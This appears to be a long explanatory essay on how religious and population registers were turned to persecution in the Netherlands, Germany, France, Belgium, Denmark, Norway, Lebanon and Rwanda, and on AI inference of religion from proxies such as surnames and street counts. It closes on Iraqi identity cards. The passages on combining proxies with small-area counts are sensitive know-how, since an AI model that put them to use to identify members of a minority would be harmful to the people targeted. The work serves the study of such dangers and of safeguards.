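# Religious Registers, Persecution and the Inference of Belief by AI

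## What a religious register is, and what it means to infer belief

A religious register is a list of named people and their religions. Governments, churches, schools and private societies have kept such lists, mostly for routine purposes such as levying taxes, arranging burials, allotting school places or counting a population. Police and soldiers later used some of these lists to find the people on them and, in the worst cases, to kill them. Repurposing means using records for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

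Artificial intelligence (AI) offers another way to learn a person's religion. Software can now estimate it from a name, a few paragraphs of writing, a phone's movements or a shopping history, without asking the person. Past persecutions are useful evidence about this ability because historians can often reconstruct what the perpetrators needed to know and how they identified people when they had no list.

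### Where officials write religion down

A census is a count of everybody in a country at one point in time. The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025) advise governments to take one at least every ten years, to record each person separately, and to produce figures for places as small as a village or a city block. They let each country decide whether to ask about religion. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet was the first to ask about it, in Brussels in 1842 and throughout Belgium four years later. He wanted to explain why populations grew and shrank, and thought that culture played a part. *Denominations of Faith in the Census* (Thorvaldsen, 2014) traces how other countries adopted Quetelet's model through the international statistical congresses.

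Religious communities have both supported and opposed census questions about religion. In Britain, Anglican and Muslim leaders lobbied for a voluntary question, which first appeared in 2001. In the United States, the American Jewish Congress campaigned in 1957 against a plan to ask about religion in the 1960 census, citing the recent persecution of Jews in Europe, and the Census Bureau dropped the plan.

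A population register is a continuously updated official record of each resident, usually with a current address. Officials amend it when someone is born, moves, marries or dies. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Population registers* puts administration, including taxation, first among a register's purposes, and also lists schooling, voting, military service and reference by police and courts.

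Germany's resident registers show how religion gets into such a system. Under the federal registration law, Gesetze im Internet's *Bundesmeldegesetz* (2024), local offices store each resident's current addresses and legal membership of a "religious society under public law", a status that the large churches and some other communities hold. Membership matters to the state chiefly because German tax offices collect a church tax from members. Bavarian offices must also send a religious society a member's data when that person registers, leaves, dies or changes church, according to Gesetze Bayern's *MeldDV*, and the societies report new members back under Gesetze Bayern's *BayGMPP*. Greifswald's *Widerspruch gegen die Übermittlung von Daten an eine öffentlich-rechtliche Religionsgesellschaft* (2025), a city notice, informs residents that the office may also pass on the names, addresses and religious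 membership of a member's relatives who belong to another religious society or to none, and that those relatives may object.

For the 2011 census, the same offices electronically sent each registered person's religious membership to the statistical offices, under a law reprinted in Universität Trier's *Zweiter Teil Datenschutz*. This also repurposed the data, but in a lawful and harmless way.

Many official records are based on membership lists that religious communities keep to track whom they have baptised, who pays dues and who may be buried in their cemeteries. Thorvaldsen reports that Swedish priests compiled the national census from their parish records between 1860 and 1945. Norway last asked about religion in its 1980 census and now relies on the membership figures of congregations that receive public money.

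An identity card carries an entry from a register, so a soldier can read the entry without visiting any office. In countries where family law depends on religion, as in Egypt, the card may state the holder's religion for ordinary legal purposes. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), an article on the misuse of population data, the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson quote a memoir that describes a cruder version. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, from 1884, each man had to wear a numbered brass tag whose shape showed his tribe. An officer looking for deer poachers walked down a line of men without a word, read the tags and picked out the men he wanted. A card that states religion works in the same way.

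### Belief, practice, membership, descent and imputation

These records rarely show what people believe. Under United Nations guidance, a census office may define religion either as a belief, whether or not any organised group shares it, or as affiliation with a group. Thorvaldsen distinguishes faith, practice and belonging to a community, and finds that the overwhelming majority of censuses have asked about belonging. One national form in IPUMS International's *Questionnaire Text*, part of an archive of census material, includes an instruction to state legal membership of a church. The British Market Research Society warns in *Collecting data on culture and religion* that "belonging" can mean formal membership to one respondent and a loose sense of identity to another.

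The Soviet census of 1937 was unusual in asking everyone aged 16 or over whether they were believers. Some people thought it risky to say yes, while others hoped that high numbers would force the authorities to reopen the churches. When a state has a stake in the answer to a question about belief, people's answers reflect fear and tactics as well as faith.

Descent is the religion of a person's parents or grandparents. Nazi law classified people by descent, so someone with three Jewish grandparents counted as a Jew whatever they believed. Imputed religion is the religion others assign to a person, which may differ from what the person believes or practises.

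Imagine a woman in Munich who does not believe in God. The registration office lists her as Protestant because her mother, a German Protestant, had her baptised and she never formally left the church. On Sundays she goes to Catholic Mass with her husband and children because she likes the singing. Her father's family were Syriac Orthodox Christians from south-eastern Turkey, and their Turkish surname leads most strangers to take her for a Muslim. Her registration, churchgoing, ancestry and surname each suggest a different religious affiliation, and none indicates her lack of belief.

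Persecutors act on the religion they attribute to people, whatever their evidence. If a mob goes by surnames, a program that labels the Munich woman a Muslim is wrong about her religion, but its label still correctly indicates that she is in danger. Statisticians have a rule against this kind of inference, at least for the related subject of ethnicity. United Nations guidance requires that people declare their own ethnicity, and warns census offices not to derive it from citizenship or country of birth.

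### Totals, street counts and names

Seltzer and Anderson sort population data by how they can be used in the field. They use "macrodata" for totals covering a country, a province or a big city. A ministry can use these totals to plan a policy or to frighten the public with a percentage, but they are of little help to police deciding which home to go to.

Small-area counts, also called mesodata, are totals for a village, tract or block that are detailed enough to guide searches. How small the area must be depends on the case. A patrol may need only the total for a small village, but the total for a large city is useless to it until broken down by ward or block. In early 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the military authorities on the West Coast tract-level totals of Japanese Americans, and then maps showing the number living on each block. An officer with such a map can decide which streets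 to search and later judge whether the search missed many people, without having any names.

Identified records, or microdata, link a named or locatable person to the trait. A persecutor can use them to summon, dismiss or arrest chosen individuals and check each name off a list. Seltzer and Anderson count staff and expertise as a further kind of help, since the Census Bureau also sent one of its senior statisticians to San Francisco to assist with the removal of Japanese Americans.

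Confidentiality laws mostly protect records that identify individuals. Statistical offices routinely publish large totals and have generally disclaimed responsibility for how others use them. This arrangement makes sense as long as nobody can combine the totals with other seemingly harmless data to recover names.

### Guessing, and being wrong

Attribute inference means estimating a trait that a person has not stated from other data about that person. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish it from looking things up. A system that finds a man's name in an online parish newsletter has looked something up, whereas one that infers from another man's posts about a family meal after sunset during Ramadan that he is probably Muslim has made an attribute inference. Mireshghallah and Li focus mainly on large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text, which can infer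 a writer's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. Researchers have paid little attention to attribute inference. Mireshghallah and Li classed 5.8 per cent of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy at leading conferences from 2016 to 2025 as work on it.

The meal after sunset is a proxy, a piece of data that correlates with religion and can stand in for it. A surname or a shop's Saturday closing can also be a proxy. On a strict view, so is the German registration entry, because it records a legal status from which a reader guesses the person's faith.

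Three statistics help in judging how good a method's guesses are. The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to the group being sought. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the method flags. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 300 members of some minority, a base rate of 3 per cent. A program flags 100 residents, and 60 of them are members. Its precision is 60 per cent, but its recall is 20 per cent because it missed 240 members. High precision is hard to reach when a group is rare, because there are so many outsiders to mistake for members.

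The same measures apply to registers, which also contain errors. Most Muslims in Germany have no religious entry in the population register, because the entry depends on a public-law status that few Muslim organisations hold. The register's recall for Muslims is therefore very low. Registers also miss people who manage to stay off them, as Jewish refugees often did in the occupied Netherlands. A comparison between a register and a list of inferred beliefs is therefore more useful if it counts the errors in both.

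How much the errors matter depends on how the results are used. For censuses that screen for disability before a follow-up survey, United Nations guidance recommends keeping missed cases to a minimum and worrying less about people flagged by mistake, because an interviewer will sort those out later. A secret police force can also follow up, by detaining and questioning the people it flags, while a militia that does not mind hurting the wrong family can act without checking.

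Guessers also use published statistics. A surname that is weak evidence by itself supports a much stronger guess when combined with small-area counts showing that most families on the street belong to the minority.

### Who would do it, and what might stop them

A threat model describes who might do harm, what they want, what they can reach and what would stop them. Security engineers draw one up before they choose a defence, because a lock that keeps out a burglar won't stop a landlord with a key.

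The most likely abusers of a religious register are a hostile government and an occupying army that inherits another government's files. Seltzer and Anderson looked at the officials who helped in the twentieth-century cases documented when they wrote, and found that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology and fear. They caution that the cases may not be representative. Still, several of these men were well-regarded heads of statistical agencies or senior technicians, so a threat model has to allow for the competent administrator who built the system and wants to see it used. It also has to allow for people who hold no office, since language models, Mireshghallah and Li argue, have put inference within reach of individuals with little technical skill.

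A persecutor's aim determines how good their information must be. Deporting an entire community requires a list of nearly all its members, but a few correct addresses are enough to terrorise it. A government can compel a phone company to hand over location records, while a private person may have only social media and a chatbot. Persecutors also need people to act on the list.

Seltzer and Anderson think few safeguards are absolute, but each can make misuse more expensive or politically harder. Making persecution less efficient reduces the number of people killed. Law is the safeguard most likely to give way in a crisis. The US War Powers Acts set aside the confidentiality of the census in both world wars. Before the second act reached Congress, the director of the Census Bureau had already indicated that he would ignore the law so that defence authorities could check on individual Japanese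 Americans.

Two safeguards, data restriction and refusal, bear most directly on AI. Data restriction means never collecting the data, or else separating, withholding, deleting or disguising them. Seltzer and Anderson call never collecting the data the "ultimate safeguard". The organisers of one sensitive survey used separation: they kept the answers and the identities in different files, and stored the file that linked them abroad, where domestic courts could not reach it. Refusal means that a model, or the company that supplies it, declines to infer religion. The closest equivalent in the older literature is the professional code under which a statistician turns down an improper request. A refusal only constrains people who have to go through the model or company that refuses.

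One objection to leaving religion out of official data, which Seltzer and Anderson record, is that nobody can know in advance which items a persecutor will find useful. In 2001 they considered this less pressing in practice than the loss of useful statistics, because states had usually picked their targets by a few familiar traits. Attribute inference strengthens the objection, because a persecutor may now be able to infer a person's religion from a surname, a street or a grocery bill.

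If programs can infer belief accurately enough, deleting the religion column from a register protects few people, and safeguards have to focus on ordinary data or the tools that interpret them. If the inferences are too error-prone or take too many resources to act on, the register remains the main danger, and refusals by AI companies address a smaller one. Registers and inference can also be combined, because a program can learn from the known examples in an old or partial register how to find everyone else.

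## Archival evidence: how registers of religion were turned against the people in them

The way persecutors repurposed a religious register is unusually well documented in the Netherlands, because Dutch and German officials corresponded about it constantly and many of their drafts, letters and circulars survive. The records begin ninety years before the German invasion, with a column for religion that few people worried about.

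### The Dutch registers before the occupation

Dutch municipalities opened population registers in 1850. They copied their first entries from the 1849 census, which had asked for religion, and they kept that column. Open Archieven's *Bevolkingsregister*, an entry from Leiden's register for 1890 to 1924, gives the name, birth date, home town and religion of a girl born in 1917, who was Dutch Reformed. Catholics, Protestants and socialists in the Netherlands then mostly had their own schools, newspapers and trade unions, so recording a person's denomination was about as ordinary as recording their occupation.

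H. W. Methorst and J. L. Lentz rebuilt the Dutch population registration system in the 1930s. Methorst ran the Central Bureau of Statistics and headed the inspectorate that supervised the population registers, and Lentz was his inspector. Methorst and Lentz (1936) explained their thinking to German statisticians in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*. They argued that a population register, unlike a census or the civil records of births, marriages and deaths, shows every place where a person has lived. They described it as a collection of "paper people" who stand in for the real ones and give the authorities whatever information they want.

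The main practical change was a personal card for each resident. A clerk could pull out a card, sort it, count it or clip a coloured tab to it, but could do none of this with a line in a bound ledger. When someone moved to another town, the old office sent the card to the new one. According to Seltzer and Anderson, Methorst wrote in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and open up new social research. The system was complete before the Germans arrived in May 1940.

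### From declared religion to grandparents

The first German order in the Netherlands to name Jews openly, dated 22 October 1940, required firms with a Jewish owner, partner or director to report themselves, so the occupiers had to define who was Jewish. Presser (1965) reprints the definition in *Ondergang*, a history of the persecution of the Dutch Jews. Under it, a Jew was anyone with at least three grandparents who were fully Jewish "by race", and a grandparent counted as fully Jewish if he or she had ever belonged to the Jewish religious community. Presser points out that the Germans claimed to be sorting people by race but classified the grandparents by membership of a congregation.

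The category then changed from declared religion to descent. The old column recorded the religion that residents or their parents had reported to the town hall, so an entry such as "Roman Catholic" did not show whether a person had Jewish grandparents. To get this information, the occupiers issued Order 6 of 10 January 1941, which required everyone with even one Jewish grandparent to register.

Presser follows this order through nine drafts. The earliest he found dates from 30 August 1940, and the drafter's covering letter already used the word *Erfassung*, which means both registration and seizure. The drafter wanted every Jewish household to fix a plaque to the exact centre of the front door and keep it clean and legible. The German administration replied that the idea was appropriate, but that it did not want to go further in the Netherlands than in Germany. It also warned against a hasty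 deadline, because thousands might gather outside Amsterdam's town hall only to be sent home.

Dutch civil servants helped to shape the order while objecting to it. K. J. Frederiks was the most senior official at the Ministry of the Interior, since the ministers had fled to London. In October 1940 he wrote to the Germans that he and his colleagues opposed such measures on principle. In the same letter he mentioned that his ministry was well advanced with an identity card that the Germans could use for their purpose. In November one of his heads of department suggested that, instead of drawing up a separate list of Jews, town halls could put special tabs on cards in the population register to show at a glance who was Jewish. He also pressed for registration by post instead of in person, and expressed satisfaction when the Germans agreed. Presser found a German document from the same days which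 shows that they preferred the post anyway, because it made less work for the offices.

Hanns Rauter, who commanded the SS and police in the Netherlands, wanted everyone down to quarter-Jews on record for police, economic, cultural and political reasons. He wrote that deciding whether and how to act on the findings could wait.

Registration cost one guilder, half of which went to the population register. Failure to register was punishable by up to five years in prison. EHRI's *Rijksinspectie van de Bevolkingsregisters*, an entry in a European portal of Holocaust archives, reports that nearly all Jews complied. Presser could not trace anyone who had refused, though he assumed that some had. He considers reasons including ignorance of the danger, pride and fear, and adds that people were already on so many cards and lists that resistance seemed pointless. Some people registered out of excessive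 caution even though the order did not apply to them. Shortly after the Dutch surrender, a professor named Posthumus had offered to make the Amsterdam Jewish community's own membership files disappear, but was flatly refused.

Municipal officials were just as diligent. By 5 May 1941, 555 of the 1,050 municipalities had sent in forms, 483 had no Jews to report, and only 12 mayors were late. One municipality, Hooge en Lage Zwaluwe, had missed the order because it did not subscribe to the official gazette. Its mayor promised to report the one person of Jewish descent he had since found.

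Mayors had to check each form against the personal card and correct it where the two disagreed. They then clipped a black tab to the card bearing a white code: J for a Jew, B I for a person with two Jewish grandparents, and B II for a person with one. The Ministry of the Interior was following a suggestion from one of its own officials. From then on, the card file that clerks used for school places and voting rolls was also an index of Jews.

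### The central file, the map and the card in the pocket

The forms then went to the inspectorate in The Hague, which Lentz now headed. He used them to build a central register of people of Jewish descent, and he set up a similar one for Roma and Sinti. He pursued missing forms himself, complaining in *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities* (1941), a letter of 21 August, that without them he had no correct count for each municipality.

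A few days later the file was ready. Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, reported that on 27 August it held 160,820 entries, 140,552 of them for Jews and the rest for people with one or two Jewish grandparents. He asked the administration, the police and the courts to use it in all relevant cases. He stressed that it included his office's rulings in doubtful cases as well as what people had declared, and that its close tie to the ordinary population register would keep the addresses up to date. This tie was very useful to the police, because a one-off list of addresses goes out of date as people move, a problem Methorst and Lentz had designed their system to prevent.

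In January 1941 Hans Böhmcker, the German commissioner for Amsterdam, demanded an inventory of where Jews lived. Twenty municipal officials prepared a first overview within ten days, according to the Design Museum. Few people can have registered under the new order by then, so the officials must have relied on records the city already held. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German educational site on Nazi history, describes a count of all citizens of the Jewish faith, which suggests that the count came from the old religion column. After additional data came in, the city had a map by May of its 85,897 Jewish residents, with each hand-placed dot standing for ten people. Anne Frank House's *The Amsterdam municipality maps out where the Jews live* calls the handover of the map to the Germans "unambiguous official collaboration".

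The map is a clear example of small-area counts made from identified records. It contained no names, but it showed the Germans which neighbourhoods to close off. Design Museum's *Mapping Modernity* places it at the centre of their debate about turning parts of Amsterdam into a ghetto, a plan they never fully carried out. The map's part in the arrests is harder to establish, because anyone with the central register already had the addresses.

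The identity card let police use information from the register on the street. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* dates the duty to own a card, for everybody aged 15 or over, to April 1941, and the duty to carry it at all times to January 1942. The card, designed by Lentz, had a photograph, a signature, an address and fingerprints. A specimen from August 1941 at Kenyon College has three watermarks in its paper, which helps explain why forgers struggled with the card. Officials stamped a J on the cards of Jews, so a policeman who knew nothing about a passer-by could see in seconds whether the person's grandparents had belonged to a Jewish congregation.

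The last steps, from card to arrest, are less well documented than the first. An SS office in Amsterdam, the Central Bureau for Jewish Emigration, organised the deportations. Oorlogsbronnen's *List of Jews of the Netherlands, in the Zentralstelle Fuer Juedische Auswanderung* describes one of its working lists, arranged by town and then by surname, which gives each person's birth date, 1941 address, occupation, marital status and religious community. From July 1942 the bureau posted call-up notices to people by name, ostensibly for labour in Germany. As fewer reported, police went to the addresses and fetched people. The Germans deported about 107,000 people and murdered about 102,000 of them.

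The register also included people the Germans did not deport. At the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, officials coordinating the murder of Europe's Jews decided to leave people with one Jewish grandparent alone for the time being. They decided the same for people with two, unless the person had married a Jew, came from a Jewish marriage or had belonged to a congregation. So even among people with the same ancestry, religious membership could decide who was deported.

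The Jewish community turned down Posthumus's offer in 1940, but a few years later people in the Dutch resistance were willing to destroy the cards. Presser knew of a young woman who tipped card trays into a canal without hesitation, and in 1943 a group attacked the Amsterdam registry.

### Germany: parish books, a sealed envelope and an unfinished card file

Within Germany, the Nazi state relied on older and more scattered records. From April 1933 civil servants had to prove that they had no Jewish grandparents, and other professions soon faced the same demand. Civil registration of births did not cover all of Germany until 1876, after the grandparents of most adults in 1933 had been born, so the proof had to come from baptismal registers. Pastors copied out extracts from these records of a sacrament as evidence of race. A grandparent's baptism in infancy was accepted as proof of non-Jewish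 descent, but a record of conversion later in life revealed the family's Jewish ancestry.

Some families kept these papers for decades. Frohman (2020) writes in a note to *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* that an Austrian office asked a friend of his in the early 2000s to document her German citizenship. She produced the ancestry booklet her family had filled in under the Nazis, in which her parents had carefully crossed out the swastikas.

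The 1933 census asked only about a person's own religion. In July 1937 the Gestapo and the SD, the SS intelligence service, met to discuss a comprehensive register of Jews. Adolf Eichmann attended. They asked for a supplementary card in the coming census on which each person would state the religion of all four grandparents. Households filled in the card on 17 May 1939 and returned it in a sealed envelope that only the statistical office was supposed to open.

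Within Germany's borders of January 1938, the census counted 233,846 "full Jews" by descent, of whom 213,930 were Jewish by religion. If the police had relied on declared religion alone, they would have missed nearly 20,000 people in this group, a recall of about 91 per cent. The card also identified 84,674 people with one or two Jewish grandparents, most of whom a column for religion would have missed.

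Historians disagree about when these cards reached the police. Götz Aly argues that officials copied the answers into the police registers straight away. Jutta Wietog, who wrote a study of Nazi census-taking, disagrees. She says the statistical office was processing the cards until March 1941 and answered only individual queries before then, and she considers large-scale use for deportation lists unlikely. Frohman cites an order of 31 March 1941 that opened the cards for comparison with the local registers, which fits Wietog's dates. Kurt Horstmann, a former department head at the West German statistical office, argued that the SD could get much the same information more easily from residents' registration files, civil records and wage-tax files. If he is right, the sealed envelope protected people very little, even if the statisticians kept its contents confidential.

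The third German instrument was the Volkskartei, or national registry, a card file arranged by year of birth that the police began to build in 1939. It was used mainly to find manpower for the war, including adults without jobs. Officials simplified it in 1942, and in 1943 Martin Bormann, the head of the Nazi Party chancellery, demanded that work on it stop, which he calculated would free about 3,000 staff. The government gave way that August, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and police, had local offices keep a supplementary file covering the same age groups.

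Frohman uses this history to argue that paper limited what the state could do with the information, because officials had to store, copy, send and sort it by hand or with the office machines of the day. He also argues that historians should not read the registers primarily as instruments of the Holocaust, but as part of a longer history of states that taxed, conscripted and looked after their residents. Some demand for registration came from outside government, including a 1902 petition for fuller registration from an association of credit-reporting agencies. Boberg (2020) likewise finds that until 1938 Nazi measures in registration and statistics continued developments from the Weimar Republic, and that the regime was unprepared for antisemitic measures on a national scale.

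Good evidence shows that paper registers had limits. The strongest counterexample is the Dutch central register, which was also on paper and worked smoothly, but it covered 160,000 people in a small country and drew on an excellent card system. Frohman adds that the Nazis could impose security arrangements in occupied countries that they could not impose at home, such as the Dutch identity card system.

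Frohman's argument about purpose is right as history, but it offers little reassurance about future threats. The administrators who built the Dutch system also had peaceful aims. His account does change the estimate of how dangerous files are when they are merely large. In 1943 a hostile government stopped work on its national registry because it could not spare the clerks, a choice that a government with software would not face.

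### Norway, Lebanon and Rwanda

The occupiers of Norway had no register like the Dutch one, so they compiled one from several sources. They ordered the synagogues in Oslo and Trondheim to hand over membership lists with birth dates, occupations and addresses, and then demanded lists of Jews who were not members. Jewish burial societies and youth groups had to supply their lists too. Officials compared these with files that the Norwegian Nazi party had gathered before the war and with information from the national statistics bureau. In early 1942 newspaper advertisements told Jews to report to the police, who stamped their papers with a J and had them fill in a long form. According to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009), a comparative study of registration and persecution, a new law in autumn 1942 obliged everyone with even one Jewish grandparent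 to give the police a current address, and the police used the answers to arrest more than 500 people.

The Norwegian list was among the most complete in occupied Europe, but nearly two-thirds of the country's roughly 2,200 Jews escaped, most of them to Sweden. After the arrest of Jewish men in October 1942, many families understood that more arrests would follow. On the evening of 25 November, members of the resistance learned of the next round-up a few hours in advance and telephoned families or knocked on their doors to warn them.

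Lebanese family law depends on a person's religious community, so the state registered everyone by sect, and in 1975 identity cards stated it. During the civil war, militiamen at roadblocks asked for the card and killed people of the wrong community. The worst such day was 6 December 1975, when Christian militiamen in Beirut stopped cars and killed Muslims. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to several hundred. Muslim and Palestinian gunmen killed Christians in the same way. No central office directed the killing, and gunmen could identify victims from the card without a list, training or access to an archive.

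Rwanda's register recorded ethnicity, not religion, but it had all the parts of the Dutch system. Seltzer and Anderson recount how the Belgian colonial administration used registration in the 1930s to fix people as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been much looser until then. The system and its identity cards outlasted independence in 1962 and were still in use when the genocide began in April 1994. Every month each local office reported the number of residents by ethnicity and the names of those who had been born, died, married or moved. Once a year it listed the whole population. Copies went to the prefecture and the capital. The planners of the killing therefore had population counts for small areas, records of named individuals, and a card they could check at a roadblock. When Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001, researchers had established that the killers used the register but had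 not yet worked out the details.

### The officials' motives

Seltzer and Anderson's finding that opportunism and professional zeal weighed more than ideology is based on a small group of men. Besides Lentz, the group includes Richard Korherr, Himmler's statistician, and Gunnar Jahn, the head of Norway's statistical office, who proposed a major new data collection under the occupation. Two French statisticians made similar proposals. Seltzer and Anderson attribute the misuse of data solely to Nazi initiative in only two of the six Holocaust cases they list, Germany and Poland. In the other four, local experts had proposed a data system or already built one.

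On 15 January 1941, five days after the order that Jews register, J.L. Lentz, head of the Dutch inspectorate of population registers, noted with satisfaction that a measure he had urged on the Germans would save the state tens of thousands of guilders and greatly simplify matters for the municipality. In May he wrote to the Germans suggesting improvements and expressing pleasure that some wishes had come true before anyone had voiced them. *Population Improvement 2.0*, a DataEthics column on Jurriën Rood's biography of Lentz, portrays him as neither an antisemite nor a convinced supporter of the occupiers, but as a man who wanted to make a very good system and came to care more about the people on paper than the real ones. He asked to resign in 1943 and was refused. EHRI catalogues the file on the refusal as *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz* (1943).

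The letters may exaggerate enthusiasm and hide fear, because officials writing to an occupying power had an incentive to sound keen. The finding also concerns the people who ran the data systems, not Rauter or Himmler, who decided how the data would be used. Seltzer and Anderson name an exception, Francis Walker, who ran the US censuses of 1870 and 1880 and whose open racism shaped his decision to count Native Americans. Still, if the finding holds even roughly, screening out fanatics would not have made these registers safe.

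### From collection to arrest

The historian Raul Hilberg divided the destruction of the Jews into four stages: definition, expropriation, concentration and annihilation. The sociologist Helen Fein later added registration to the first stage because, in Tammes's summary, a definition does not provide names and addresses. The registers make it possible to divide this early part of the process into smaller steps.

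The process begins with the routine collection of data on religion for taxes, family law or statistics. Then a new authority, or an old one with new aims, redefines who belongs to the group, so the existing records no longer match the definition. The authority requires people to supply the missing information under threat of punishment and seeks older records from churches and congregations. Clerks mark the ordinary files, and officials copy the marked entries into a separate police file, which is linked to the ordinary register to keep addresses current. A stamped identity card then shows the classification to any patrol, so police can arrest people at a roadblock as well as at home.

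The order varies, and some cases skip steps. In Lebanon, the routine collection of religious data led directly to its use at roadblocks. In Rome, in October 1943, the SS officer Theodor Dannecker had a recently stolen membership list of the Jewish community, a list of names from the Italian interior ministry and a map of the city. Rumours of the operation had gone round for days, and many people on the lists had already left home or gone into hiding.

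The archives document this chain of office work best, which creates a bias. Historians know most about the places where registration went smoothly, because diligent offices produced paper. A registration form went into a numbered folder, but a neighbour's tip to the police may have left no trace. A name on a transport list does not show whether the police found that person through the card, an informer or chance. The collector Michael Bulmash writes in his catalogue note to Lentz's letter that the SS used the records, the identity cards and the dot maps to compile transport lists. The note cannot show how much each contributed, and probably no single file could.

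The files also cannot establish how many victims the persecutors would have found without them. In Bulgarian-occupied northern Greece, where the largest Jewish community was in Kavala, the authorities also registered Jews. Tammes cites a survivor who thought the registration was unnecessary because everybody already knew who was Jewish.

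## Case histories of persecution without a religious register

The authorities may have gained little from registration in Kavala, where everybody supposedly knew who was Jewish. Registration could matter more in a city of millions, where most residents are strangers to one another. France is a good test of whether a government that doesn't record religion leaves an invader with no such information to seize, because its census had not asked about religion since 1872.

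### France

On 27 September 1940 the German military administration ordered Jews in the occupied north of France to register by 20 October. The order applied to anyone who belonged or had belonged to the Jewish religion, or who had more than two Jewish grandparents. No French office held records that could show who met this definition, so the Germans depended on people coming forward. In Paris, people registered at their local police station.

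The Paris police chief reported the result in a letter of 26 October, translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *French Police Report Concerning the Identification of the Jews*. Between 3 and 19 October, police stations had registered 149,734 people, 85,664 of them French and 64,070 foreign. The police were already calling them back to collect identity cards marked with the word "Jew", and had also counted 7,737 private businesses and 3,456 companies. The chief warned that the list might be incomplete, because the French authorities had no official documents showing who was Jewish and some Jews were outside the occupied zone.

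About 200,000 Jews lived in Paris and its suburbs before the war, according to Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022), a Belgian educational association. The number who registered was three-quarters of that. Many Parisians had fled south in June 1940, so the proportion of Jews still in the city who registered must have been higher.

Some Jews registered in response to a public notice. Jews of the Somme's *Additional material accompanying the exhibit* includes a letter of 18 October 1940 from Marc Adler of Amiens, who wrote to the "Office for the Census of Jews" because he had read in the newspaper that Jews must register. Foreign Jews probably had a further reason, since the police already kept files on them as foreigners and failing to register could put their right to remain at risk. Deportations from Paris to the death camps had not yet begun in October 1940, so people were weighing a known penalty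 against a danger they could not foresee.

A police official, André Tulard, turned the declarations into a card file. It had about 600,000 cards, roughly four for each registered person, in separate sets sorted by name, address, occupation and nationality. Blue cards were for French Jews, and orange and beige ones for foreign and stateless Jews. The police could use the address set to work through a street and the nationality set to arrest foreigners first, which Vichy, the French government that collaborated with Germany, found easier to accept. *French Bureaucrats and Anti-Jewish Persecution* (Joly, 2019) describes the police unit that ran the file, known as the "Jewish service", as the main body watching Jews in the Paris region.

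The police passed the file to Theodor Dannecker, who later ran the arrests in Rome. In May 1941 they used it to summon 6,694 foreign Jews for an "examination of their situation". The police arrested the 3,710 who came, and the other 45 per cent stayed away. On 16 and 17 July 1942, 1,600 two-man teams of French police went to people's homes instead and arrested 12,884 men, women and children.

The list also went out of date. Jews of the Somme's *Who is a Jew?* counts about 93 registrations in that department in autumn 1940, but fewer than 50 Jews known to the authorities there by June 1942. Some had presumably moved away, which a Dutch personal card would have shown. Historians cannot check how accurate the Paris file was. In 1991 the lawyer and historian Serge Klarsfeld thought he had found it in government storage, but a commission concluded in 1996 that the cards were a later file of people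 already arrested. The original may have been among files that officials destroyed in 1948 and 1949.

The French case shows that the lack of a religious register does not by itself stop a persecutor from identifying a minority. The German occupiers had no religious data, yet they had a count of the Jews in Paris within a month. They relied on obedient police stations and, above all, on the compliance of the people they were counting.

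### Belgium and Denmark

The Belgian officials who ran the ministries under German occupation refused to help pass anti-Jewish measures, so the Germans issued them themselves. An order of 28 October 1940 made Jews register with their municipality. A year later the Germans set up the Association of Jews in Belgium, which every Jew had to join, and so obtained a second list, kept by Jews under German supervision.

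About 43,000 people registered with the association, but Belgium had about 66,000 Jews in May 1940, so roughly a third were missing from the register. Eichmann nevertheless presented 43,000 at the Wannsee Conference as the total number of Jews in Belgium, an easy mistake to make when the only figures come from the register.

The Germans arrested around 10,000 people on the basis of their membership of the association, and deported about 25,000 in all. They must have found many of the rest by other methods. Informers earned between 100 and 200 francs for each person they betrayed. Felix Lauterborn, a collaborator, testified after the war that paid informers had supplied the information for 80 per cent of arrests in Antwerp. Lauterborn was on trial and had reason to blame others, so the figure is only a rough indication. After the deportations began, Jewish partisans destroyed some of the association's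 records.

In Denmark the German occupiers did not order a registration of Jews. The Danish government stayed in office until August 1943 and refused to consider anti-Jewish laws. German diplomats in Copenhagen kept the subject off the agenda because they feared losing the government's cooperation. When that cooperation ended, the Germans turned to the Jewish community's own files.

According to a Swedish newspaper account that the Jewish Telegraphic Agency relayed in October 1943, three armed men forced clerks at the community's offices to hand over its records of births, marriages and deaths on 31 August, and armed Gestapo agents returned on 17 September and took lists of members and refugees. The dispatch also contains some doubtful wartime rumours, including one about refugees swimming to Sweden naked. The second raid is better supported, because the *List of Documents* in a scholarly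 source edition includes the community's own description of the search, written that day for the Danish foreign ministry.

These were religious registers, although the state had not made them. They listed only members, but the Nazi rule of descent covered substantially more people, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Flight and Rescue of the Jews of Denmark*.

The gaps mattered little. In a chapter of Jensen and Jensen's *Denmark and the Holocaust* (2003), the historian Michael Mogensen describes systematic registration of Jews and their homes before the raid on the night of 1 October. About 1,800 German police went out across Copenhagen, guided by Danish Nazis who knew the city. The raid caught 284 people across the country. The German police commander reported that the result was nil because the Jews had already left their homes.

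Werner Best, the senior German diplomat, had leaked the date to a colleague, who warned his Danish contacts. Mogensen thinks Best did so to keep a working relationship with the Danish administration. More than 7,000 people then crossed to Sweden, mostly in fishing boats, and many officers of the Danish coastal guard ignored them or helped. The Germans had gone to Jews' homes only a month after seizing the files, and the addresses seem to have been accurate. But, as in Norway, a warning had come in time, and too few people in Denmark were willing to help stop the Jews from leaving.

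### Baghdad

In the cases so far, somebody had written down who was Jewish, even if only under threat. In Iraq's civil war, gunmen worked out people's sect for themselves. Sunnis and Shia look alike and mostly speak the same language, and Iraqi identity cards did not state which a Muslim was. The cards did give names, and TIME reported in 2006 that a first name was the only outward sign of sect many Iraqis had.

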